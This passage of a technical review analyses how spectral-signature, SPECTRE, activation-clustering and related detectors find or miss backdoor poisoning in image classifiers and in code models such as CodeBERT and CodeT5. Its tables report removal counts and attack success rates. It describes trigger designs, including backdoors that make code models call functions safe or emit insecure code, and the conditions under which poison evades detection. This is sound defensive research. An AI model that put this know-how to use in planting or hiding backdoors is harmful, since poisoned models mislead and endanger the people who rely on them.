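| 1 | 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 | 83% |
| 2 | 500 | 99% | 172 | 186 | 495 | 91% |
| 2 | 250 | 89% | 9 | 35 | 237 | 82% |
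| 2 | 125 | 11% | 0 | 6 | 118 | 14% |
| 3 | 500 | 99% | 147 | 204 | 486 | 97% |
| 3 | 250 | 91% | 0 | 35 | 241 | 37% |
| 3 | 125 | 62% | 0 | 4 | 122 | 35% |

With one pattern, filtering with the top singular vector removed the backdoor at 500 poisoned images but not at 250. SPECTRE reduced the attack success rate to 0.2% or less in all nine cases. The 2-means results come from an idealized version of activation clustering, in which an oracle identifies the cluster with more poison.

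The removal counts are more reliable than the success rates, because each success rate comes from a single retrained network. With three patterns and 250 images, the success rate fell from 91% to 37% even though the rule had removed no poison.

Several of the zeros are also lower than chance. Removing 375 of 5,250 images at random would catch about 18 of 250 poisoned ones, but with three patterns, removing images by their scores along the top singular vector caught none. That can happen if the poisoned images vary less than the clean ones along that vector and so lie near the middle.

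Detection changes most sharply with the poison fraction in clean-label attacks. In one version, which used distorted images of deer with a patch in each corner, filtering by the top singular vector removed all the poisoned images when there were 250, but only 1 when there were 125. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with 250 poisoned images and still succeeded 84% of the time with 125. The theory predicts an abrupt change of this kind when the shift lies along a natural axis of the within-group covariance.

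### What several patterns do to a single direction

With m patterns, the class contains a clean group and m poisoned groups, each with its own shift. If the shifts are perpendicular and have the same length δ, no direction gains more than εδ²/m in variance. For 500 poisoned images with two patterns, this limit is 0.045δ², the same as for 250 with one pattern. Filtering by the top singular vector removed similar shares of the poison in these two cases, 34% and 41%.

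The real shifts are unlikely to be perpendicular, because all the poisoned images start as trucks and the network has to move all of them towards "deer". Plots by Hayase and colleagues give mixed evidence on this. With two patterns and 500 images, whitening with the true clean covariance showed poisoned samples in several distinct clusters. But the top direction after whitening separated the poisoned samples as a whole from the clean ones when there were three patterns and 500 images.

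Using several patterns weakens the attack when only one of them is present at test time. With 500 images and two patterns, the attack succeeded 83% of the time with a single pixel and 99% with both.

A second trigger pattern can also make the poison easier to detect. Hayase and colleagues tested periodic triggers, which are faint stripes across the whole image. With 500 poisoned images, filtering along the top singular vector removed 19 of them when all the stripes ran in one direction, but 176 when half ran in another. One of the two patterns may have shifted the features in a direction of higher variance, but the published counts are not broken down by stripe direction.

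### What whitening changes

SPECTRE differs from the original rule in several ways, so its success alone does not show that whitening matters. Hayase and colleagues therefore removed its components one at a time. All three versions in the next table use the QUE score. The first omits whitening, the second whitens with the ordinary covariance of the whole class, and the third is the full method.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed with robust whitening |
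|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic, one pattern | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Periodic, one pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Periodic, one pattern | 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |
| Periodic, two patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Pixel, one pattern | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| Pixel, one pattern | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Pixel, three patterns | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |

For the single periodic pattern with 500 images, the count rises from 19 to 493 although the network and the poison are the same. The poisoned images were therefore already distinguishable in the features, but in directions where the features vary little. The variance of the clean samples in other directions can explain why the original rule failed here, but a small δ cannot.

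Ordinary whitening works even though it erases the excess variance along the shift. No direction then stands out, so the QUE score reduces to the squared distance from the class mean, and poisoned samples can still be far from that mean. At ε = 9.1%, a shift adds as much as 10 to a poisoned sample's squared distance, while ordinary variation contributes about 1 for each of the k dimensions. This is often enough to rank many poisoned samples near the top. Robust whitening keeps the excess variance, so the score can also give more weight to the directions that contain it.

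Whitening reveals more than a difference in means. The table below shows how many poisoned images remained after removal with three versions of the score.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Distance from the mean (α = 0) | QUE score (α = 4) | Top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel pattern | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixel patterns | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixel patterns | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

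In the first row, the top direction after whitening missed 118 images, while the original rule missed 29 without whitening. Hayase and colleagues found that the poisoned group varied widely in many directions and that the top direction was 35.7° away from the shift. The angle alone would do little harm, since the gap between the means along that direction would still be 81% of its full length. The wide spread of the poisoned group matters more, because it places some poisoned images close to the clean mean. This spread is also why distance from the mean works well here, since it counts the spread in every direction. Although this attack is the simplest in the study, the model with two shifted groups of similar shape does not describe it well.

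In the last row, the poisoned group stood out in only one direction. Distance from the mean includes every direction, so noise in the other directions weakened the signal.

### The same trigger on other classes

Changing the two classes while keeping the triggers also varies the shift and the clean variance. Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks on nine more pairs of classes. With one pattern and 500 poisoned images, filtering by the top singular vector removed between 195 and 491 of the poisoned images. After retraining, the backdoor still had a success rate of at least 36% when 77 or more poisoned images remained, but below 5% when 41 or fewer did. The good result for trucks labelled as deer was therefore partly due to the choice of classes.

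With one trigger pattern, SPECTRE removed at least 493 of 500 poisoned images for every pair, and at least 118 when there were only 125. With three patterns and 125 images, it removed at least 108 for four of the nine pairs, but at most one for three others. For the pair of dogs and cats, the attack success rate after SPECTRE was 67%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network merges the clean and poisoned samples before the layer they examined, but they did not check earlier layers.

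### Spectral signatures in code models

In October 2025, Le and colleagues tested whether the settings used for images suit models of computer code. The models write a one-line summary of a program, and the backdoor makes them output a fixed sentence claiming that the function is safe. The fixed trigger is always the same piece of inserted code, the grammatical trigger is generated at random from a set of rules, and the adaptive trigger renames variables differently depending on the program.

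They varied the number k of singular vectors (seven values), the model that supplies the features (CodeBERT or CodeT5) and the share of the data removed (10% or 15%). They tried all 28 combinations on each trigger at three poison rates. The original image method uses k = 1, and later work on code usually uses k = 10 with the same removal rule. The table compares the attack success rate after retraining for this usual setting and the best of the 28.

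| Trigger | Training data poisoned | Usual setting for code | Best of 28 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39% | 14% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the usual setting does worse than the best setting in six of the nine cases, by an average of 42 percentage points. Their figures show a lower success rate for the usual setting in only five cases, with an average difference of 50 points. The best setting was picked from 28 trials after seeing the results, so its success rate partly reflects luck and a defender should expect to do worse.

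The settings differed most clearly from the image default at the 1% poisoning rate, where k had to be at least 10, as described in the earlier discussion of singular vectors. No single setting worked in every case. On average, CodeBERT's features gave better results against fixed and grammatical triggers, and CodeT5's against adaptive ones, but most of these differences were smaller than the uncertainty. Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered the average success rate from 78% to 67%.

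A check on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, used 1% poison. Raising k from 10 to 50 lowered the success rate from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive trigger and from 100% to 50% for the grammatical one, but did not change it for the fixed one. The test probably contained only a handful of triggered programs, because the rates are such round fractions, so it is weak support for a larger k.

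Le and colleagues also looked at the poisoned programs that the method missed. With CodeT5's features and the adaptive trigger at 1%, these contained 23 inserted trigger elements on average, compared with 42 in the programs it caught. This fits the idea that a weaker trigger causes a smaller displacement. With CodeBERT's features, however, the missed programs contained more trigger elements than the caught ones, 57 compared with 47. The missed programs were also longer, so the natural variation between programs may have hidden the trigger.

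The share of poison removed poorly predicted whether the backdoor survived. Its rank correlation with the success of the defence was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. This agrees with the earlier point that a backdoor can survive at high poison rates even when most of the poison is gone.

### Separating the trigger from the change of label

In most of these attacks, the poisoned samples, unlike the clean ones, contain a trigger and come from another class. Two recent studies change only one of these factors.

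*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) uses a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned samples already belong to the target class, on spiking networks, whose units communicate through discrete pulses. The data consist of timed events, and the trigger changes when the events happen but not how many each pixel records. In two of six combinations of network and dataset, scoring samples along the top singular vector caught every poisoned sample and flagged 1% of the clean ones. However, the clean samples had been randomly augmented (given small changes during training) and the poisoned ones had not, and that difference alone could have separated them. When the study replaced the poisoned samples with augmented clean ones, the AUROC dropped to chance, at 0.50 and 0.48. When it augmented both groups and kept the trigger, the AUROC stayed at 1.00, so the trigger alone was enough to separate the groups in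 these two combinations. In the other four, the AUROC ranged from 0.26 to 0.83, so the same kind of trigger does not always produce a shift detectable along the top singular vector.

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tests an attack with no trigger. The models turn descriptions into code, and the attacker replaces secure code with insecure code that does the same job but leaves the description unchanged. Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering could isolate the poisoned samples in any of three models. The theory predicts this failure because the features come from the part of the model that reads the description. With no trigger there, the average displacement is zero, and poisoned and clean descriptions of the same kind of task should have similar means. The small dataset, with only 1,335 descriptions, may also have contributed,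 and Improta did not run a matching attack with a trigger on the same data to rule this out.

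## Triggers and classes that two shifted groups do not describe

Most published triggers leave two distinguishable groups in the target class, but simple methods often miss them. In some attacks, the shift between the groups lies in a direction that these methods have trouble detecting, depends on the content of the image, or appears in only some training runs. A class can also contain a second group that no attacker planted, which makes it harder to tell whether a detected group comes from a backdoor.

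### Six existing attacks compared

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested four detection methods on six existing attacks. Each attack used 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, about 3% of the images with the target label. The table gives averages over three training runs. The silhouette score compares the true clean and poisoned groups, so it doesn't depend on how well a clustering algorithm performed.

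| Trigger | Silhouette score | Removed by top singular vector | Removed by activation clustering | Removed by SCAn | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.47 | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Visible pattern that differs between images | 0.44 | 88% | 31% | 63% | 100% |
| Patch, clean-label | 0.40 | 94% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Faint pattern that differs between images | 0.39 | 64% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
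| Patch that works on one source class | 0.29 | 63% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint image over the whole picture | 0.26 | 54% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in all six attacks and discarded only 0.2% of the clean ones, so the groups were distinguishable even in the attacks that the other methods largely missed.

Across the six attacks, the silhouette score has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the results of the top singular vector, but only 0.20 with those of SCAn. This is expected because the silhouette score and the top singular vector both use ordinary distances, while SCAn rescales the features first.

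Filtering by the top singular vector removed about 63% of the poison in two of the attacks. After retraining, the faint pattern that differs between images worked on only 1% of test images, but the source-specific patch still worked on 96%.

Qi and colleagues also showed that attacks designed to reduce the separation could defeat all four methods. The groups still differed when the researchers fitted a boundary using the true labels, but some of that difference may come from the fitting itself. With 150 poisoned samples and 64 features, the best linear boundary would separate the two groups by about 0.7 standard deviations even if both came from the same distribution.

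### Poisoned images in fixed features

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) studies an attack in which the poisoned training images do not contain the trigger. They look like ordinary images of the target class and have correct labels, but an existing network gives them features similar to those of source images stamped with the trigger. The victim keeps that network's earlier layers fixed and trains only the last one, so training cannot amplify the trigger in the features in the way Tran and colleagues proposed.

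Saha and colleagues tested spectral scoring on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, with 800 clean and 100 poisoned images in each target class. The 135 highest-scoring images, which were removed, included no poisoned images in eight pairs, 55 in one pair and 8 in the other. Removing 135 images at random would have eliminated about 15 poisoned images per pair.

They attribute the failure to a lack of separation between the groups. But if the groups had simply overlapped, spectral scoring would have done about as well as chance. The poisoned images may have varied less than the clean ones along the top singular vector, as with the zeros in the pixel attacks of Hayase and colleagues.

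The shift was also not necessarily small. Before poisoning, the classifier assigned 98.7% of stamped source images to their correct class. If the poisoned images had features similar to those of the stamped images, they should have been some distance from the clean target images, but Saha and colleagues do not report that distance. With 900 images and 4,096 features, a shift would have to be about 4.6 standard deviations to be detected even if the noise were equal in every direction, so a moderate shift could have gone unnoticed.

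Training the last three layers instead of one weakened the attack. In a version built on features from an earlier layer, the network's accuracy on stamped source images rose from 50% to 65%. The spectral test was not repeated on these networks, so it is unknown whether letting the features change would have made the poison easier to find.

### Warped images

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) used a slight warp of the whole image as the trigger. When Nguyen and Tran projected the features of 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images onto the top singular vector, the two groups overlapped completely. The warped images made up 19% of the total, so rarity cannot explain the overlap.

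Nguyen and Tran suggest that earlier attacks left a spectral signature because a few neurons responded very strongly to the trigger. They found no such neurons when they pruned the warped-image networks. However, the number of neurons does not matter by itself. A shift of 10 in one feature has about the same length as a shift of 0.44 in each of 512 features, so each adds about the same variance along its own direction. Spreading the response over many neurons would hide the shift only if it also made the shift shorter or turned it towards a direction that the top singular vector misses.

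The training procedure may be a better explanation. The attacker controlled it and trained the network on images with other random warps, which kept their correct labels and outnumbered the poisoned images two to one. The network therefore had to distinguish one particular warp from similar ones. An attacker who only supplies data might not be able to make a network do this.

In a re-test from October 2026, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* reports silhouette scores of 0.34 to 0.56 for warped images on four datasets, with 5% of the training set poisoned. These scores come from two-dimensional t-SNE maps, so they cannot be compared directly with those of Qi and colleagues. They still suggest that warped images can form separate groups even if the top singular vector does not reveal them.

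The maps also show that the warped images split into subgroups by original class. This lowers the silhouette score even when every subgroup is easy to separate from the clean images. Suppose the poisoned samples form two tight, equal clumps 8 apart, each 10 away from a tight clean group. A poisoned sample is then on average 4 away from the other poisoned samples and 10 away from the clean ones, so its score is (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. If the poisoned samples formed a single tight clump, the score would be close to 1.

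A mixture with one clean group and several poisoned ones better describes both this case and triggers with several patterns. It also fits the repair experiments of Ahlers and colleagues, which suggested that poisoned images from many classes can form several groups, all shifted in a similar way.

### Triggers that work on only one class

Tang and colleagues studied triggers that work on one source class but not on others. In one network trained on road signs, adding the trigger caused 98% of images from the source class to be classified as the target class, but only 4.7% of images from other classes. The training data included images from other classes that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels, so the network's output had to depend on both the trigger and the rest of the image.

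In a plot of the top two singular vectors, the poisoned and clean images separated clearly with an ordinary trigger but overlapped with the source-specific one. Tang and colleagues conclude that the source-specific trigger made the features of the two groups much harder to distinguish.

This attack breaks the assumption that the trigger adds the same vector to every image, but the images under the target label could still form two groups. The poisoned images there all come from the source class, so their average displacement is still a single mean shift. The overlap in the plot shows only that this shift is small along the two directions in which the class varies most.

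Qi and colleagues' results support this reading. SPECTRE and SCAn removed all the poison from their source-specific attack, and its silhouette score was slightly higher than that of the trigger that lays a faint image over the whole picture. They also note that a visible separation remained when the network was trained with standard data augmentation. The failure in the first two directions is therefore mostly due to where the shift lies, and rescaling the features can fix it.

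### Different runs of the same attack

In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used rotation as the trigger on road signs and faces. The groups separated in some training runs and mixed in others, although the runs differed only in their random seeds.

The results could change completely from one run to the next. For faces rotated by 90°, spectral scoring found no poison in three of five runs. Its average detection rate over all five was 40%, so it must have caught every poisoned image in the other two. In one road-sign setting, activation clustering caught more than 98% of the poison in four runs and none in the fifth. It also discarded almost 40% of the clean road signs on average.

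The theory allows such abrupt changes because the top singular vector can switch axes when the shift reaches a critical size, as in the earlier two-axis case. A small difference in what the network learns could therefore determine whether the method finds nearly all the triggered inputs or almost none. For clustering, the random starting centres may also contribute.

The comparison by Qi and colleagues may show the same behaviour. Several of the averages for activation clustering and SCAn are close to one third or two thirds, which would happen if a method succeeded completely in one or two of the three runs. Both methods first decide whether a class is suspicious, so a change in that decision between runs could produce this pattern even if the features changed little.

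How far triggered inputs separate also depends on the dataset. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* reports a silhouette score of 0.47 for a faint image blended over CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 0.02 for the same kind of trigger on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded on 99% of test images in both cases. A patch trigger on Imagenette scored 0.59, so the dataset alone does not explain the low score. Rankings of attacks by degree of separation were similar for two convolutional networks (a rank correlation of 0.85) but much less similar for a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

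### A strong signal or a separate rule

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisoned and clean samples usually separate. The first, which is close to Tran and colleagues' amplification argument, is that the network learns a response to the trigger so strong that it overwhelms everything else in the image. The second is that the network learns a separate rule for poisoned samples, based only on the trigger, and so need not give them the same features as real members of the class. Qi and colleagues regard the two as complementary and offer both as intuitions. Their own attacks work against both at once, so their success does not show which one is right.

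Tang and colleagues poisoned a road-sign dataset with 200 images from one class, stamped with the trigger, and included no correctly labelled stamped images. When they then added the trigger to random images that belonged to no class, the network assigned 98.7% of them to the target class. The trigger was therefore enough by itself, as expected if the network had learned a separate rule. But the network assigned only 54.6% of stamped road signs from all classes to the target. Using 2,000 poisoned images from the same class raised this only to 67.1%, while using 2,000 from ten classes raised it to 95.8%.

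These figures are evidence against the strong form of both explanations. If the network had used a rule that ignored the rest of the image, or a signal that overwhelmed it, it should have assigned nearly all stamped road signs to the target class. The trigger seems to have competed with the evidence for each image's real class. Training had made the response to the trigger strong enough for the source class in the poisoned data, but often too weak for other classes. This resembles the linear model in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, where training strengthens the response only as far as the labels require.

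If a stronger signal causes the separation, networks that respond more strongly to the trigger should also separate the groups more. We can check this roughly with the measurements in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. Seven data-poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10 had success rates above 90% at their higher poison rates. Across these attacks, the rank correlation between the silhouette score and the largest response in any channel of the last convolutional layer is only 0.07.

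Lowering the poison rate gives conflicting results. When the poison fell from 5% to 0.3% of the training set, the largest single-channel response to a patch trigger rose from 3.9 to 8.0, but the silhouette score fell from 0.51 to 0.36. Another measure of the distance between the groups, computed on test images, rose from 2.0 to 2.5. The silhouette score may have fallen partly because the poisoned group was smaller. Also, a single channel's response measures the trigger's displacement, which can differ greatly from the mean shift.

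None of this evidence clearly distinguishes between the two explanations. A control group of mislabelled images without a trigger, which is missing here, would test them more directly. If those images separated from the clean ones just as well, the trigger signal could not be the main cause.

### Natural features that act as triggers

Finding two groups in a class does not show that one of them is poisoned. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no method can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

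Suppose that 5% of the cats in one dataset wear hats because their owners dressed them up. In a second dataset, an attacker has added hats to 5% of the cats, and the resulting images have exactly the same distribution as those in the first. An algorithm given only the images and labels cannot distinguish the two datasets, so it cannot report poison in the second without also reporting it in the first.

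Khaddaj and colleagues tested this idea by pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other images then made the network more likely to classify them as cats. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ImageNet network trained on unmodified data predict "tennis ball". They cite earlier work in which antlers similarly made CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer".

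The earlier example of birds in flight raised the same problem. Robust statistics avoids it by assuming something about the clean distribution, for example that it is Gaussian. Khaddaj and colleagues object that nobody knows how to describe the distribution of real images well enough to justify such an assumption. Their argument implies that a detector's success depends on how well its assumptions fit the case. Detection can still work in practice, because a coloured pixel that appears only under one label is not a common natural feature.

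The same ambiguity can affect methods that inspect a trained network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, raises the concern that detectors could mistake "natural vulnerabilities" in clean networks for backdoors. It hypothesizes that networks with more of these vulnerabilities may produce more false alarms.

### Undeclared classes

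A second group can also come from mislabelled images with no trigger. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, gave all the training images of one CIFAR-10 class (the hidden class) the label of another (the target class), which left nine labels for ten kinds of object. Over all 90 pairs of classes, the network assigned 93.4% of new hidden-class images to the target class. Its accuracy on the other classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean networks. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures, it assigned 77.2% of hidden-class images to the target class.

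Here the trigger displacement is zero, so the mean shift is the difference between the mean features of the two classes. Two groups with different means can therefore appear even though the network has no backdoor in the usual sense. The CIFAR-10 groups are also equal in size, so squared spectral scores could not distinguish them.

Yang and colleagues point out that a cluster does not show whether a subgroup legitimately belongs to the class. The features alone may look similar for legitimate subgroups, such as cats and dogs under the label "pets", and for an undeclared class that does not belong there.

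Yang and colleagues searched each network for artificial inputs that it confidently assigned to a known class even though their features pointed away from those of every known class. They often found such inputs in networks with a hidden class, and pictures generated from them showed recognisable parts of that class, such as the wings of planes. This suggests that these networks had kept separate features for the mislabelled images even without a trigger, as the separate-rule explanation would predict. The support is indirect, because they did not measure the distance between the two groups in the training data.

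### Assumptions that defenders can add

Defenders can respond by using information that the features of one class do not contain. The exclusionary reclassification test of Chen and colleagues retrains the network without the suspicious cluster, then uses the new network to classify that cluster. The test would not flag cats with added hats, since the new network should still recognise them as cats. It could struggle with an undeclared class, because the new network would have no correct label for those images.

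SCAn's comparison between classes also helps, provided that natural subgroups are about equally pronounced in most of them.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average output for the given label on images with a certain feature, when the training set contains k other images with that feature. The strength of the feature at k is

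g(k + 1) − g(k)

For a successful backdoor, g must be low with no poisoned images and high with all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that an even stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's, so a defender has at least as much reason to worry about it.

That argument shows that the strength is high for some k, but the method measures it at a particular k. The choice of k made a large difference in one experiment with 5% of the training set poisoned. Random halves of the dataset contained so many poisoned images that adding another had almost no effect, and the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61. Random subsets of 30% raised the AUROC to 0.99. These values apply only when the defender already knows which images are poisoned. The practical version, which has to search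 for them, reached between 0.74 and 0.96 in eight experiments.

The method also takes a lot of computation. For each experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data to estimate how each training image affects the others. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% of images, or 20% in one case, and retrained. The table gives the accuracy on stamped test images, measured against their true labels, for four of the experiments. Accuracy on clean images without a defence was 86% to 87%.

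| Attack | Training set poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Top singular vector | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels, first attack | 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 31% | 85% |
| Changed labels, second attack | 1.5% | 50% | 49% | 45% | 78% | 84% |
| Clean-label | 1.5% | 76% | 83% | 81% | 85% | 84% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 42% | 51% | 51% | 86% | 85% |

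The strongest-feature method restored most of the accuracy in every case, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about one to three percentage points. The top singular vector did just as well on the two clean-label attacks.

SPECTRE's poor results in the study by Khaddaj and colleagues are hard to reconcile with those of Qi and colleagues, where it removed nearly all the poison from six attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues used at least five times as many poisoned images, which should have made detection easier. The two studies used different networks, and Khaddaj and colleagues do not report how much poison each method removed. The difference in results could come from the features, the settings or the choice of which class to filter.

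The detector of Yang and colleagues learns which features belong to each known class from 30 trusted clean images of that class, and it does not need the training data. It separated networks with a hidden class from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on TinyImageNet. Two existing backdoor detectors scored no higher than 0.60 on either dataset. Each comparison included only ten clean networks, so these values are imprecise.

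The trusted images determine which groups the detector accepts. If the defender's sample of "pets" includes both cats and dogs, the detector treats both kinds of features as known. If the sample contains only cats, the detector could mistake the dogs for an undeclared class. Yang and colleagues did not test their detector on classes with legitimate subgroups, so its false alarm rate on them is unknown.
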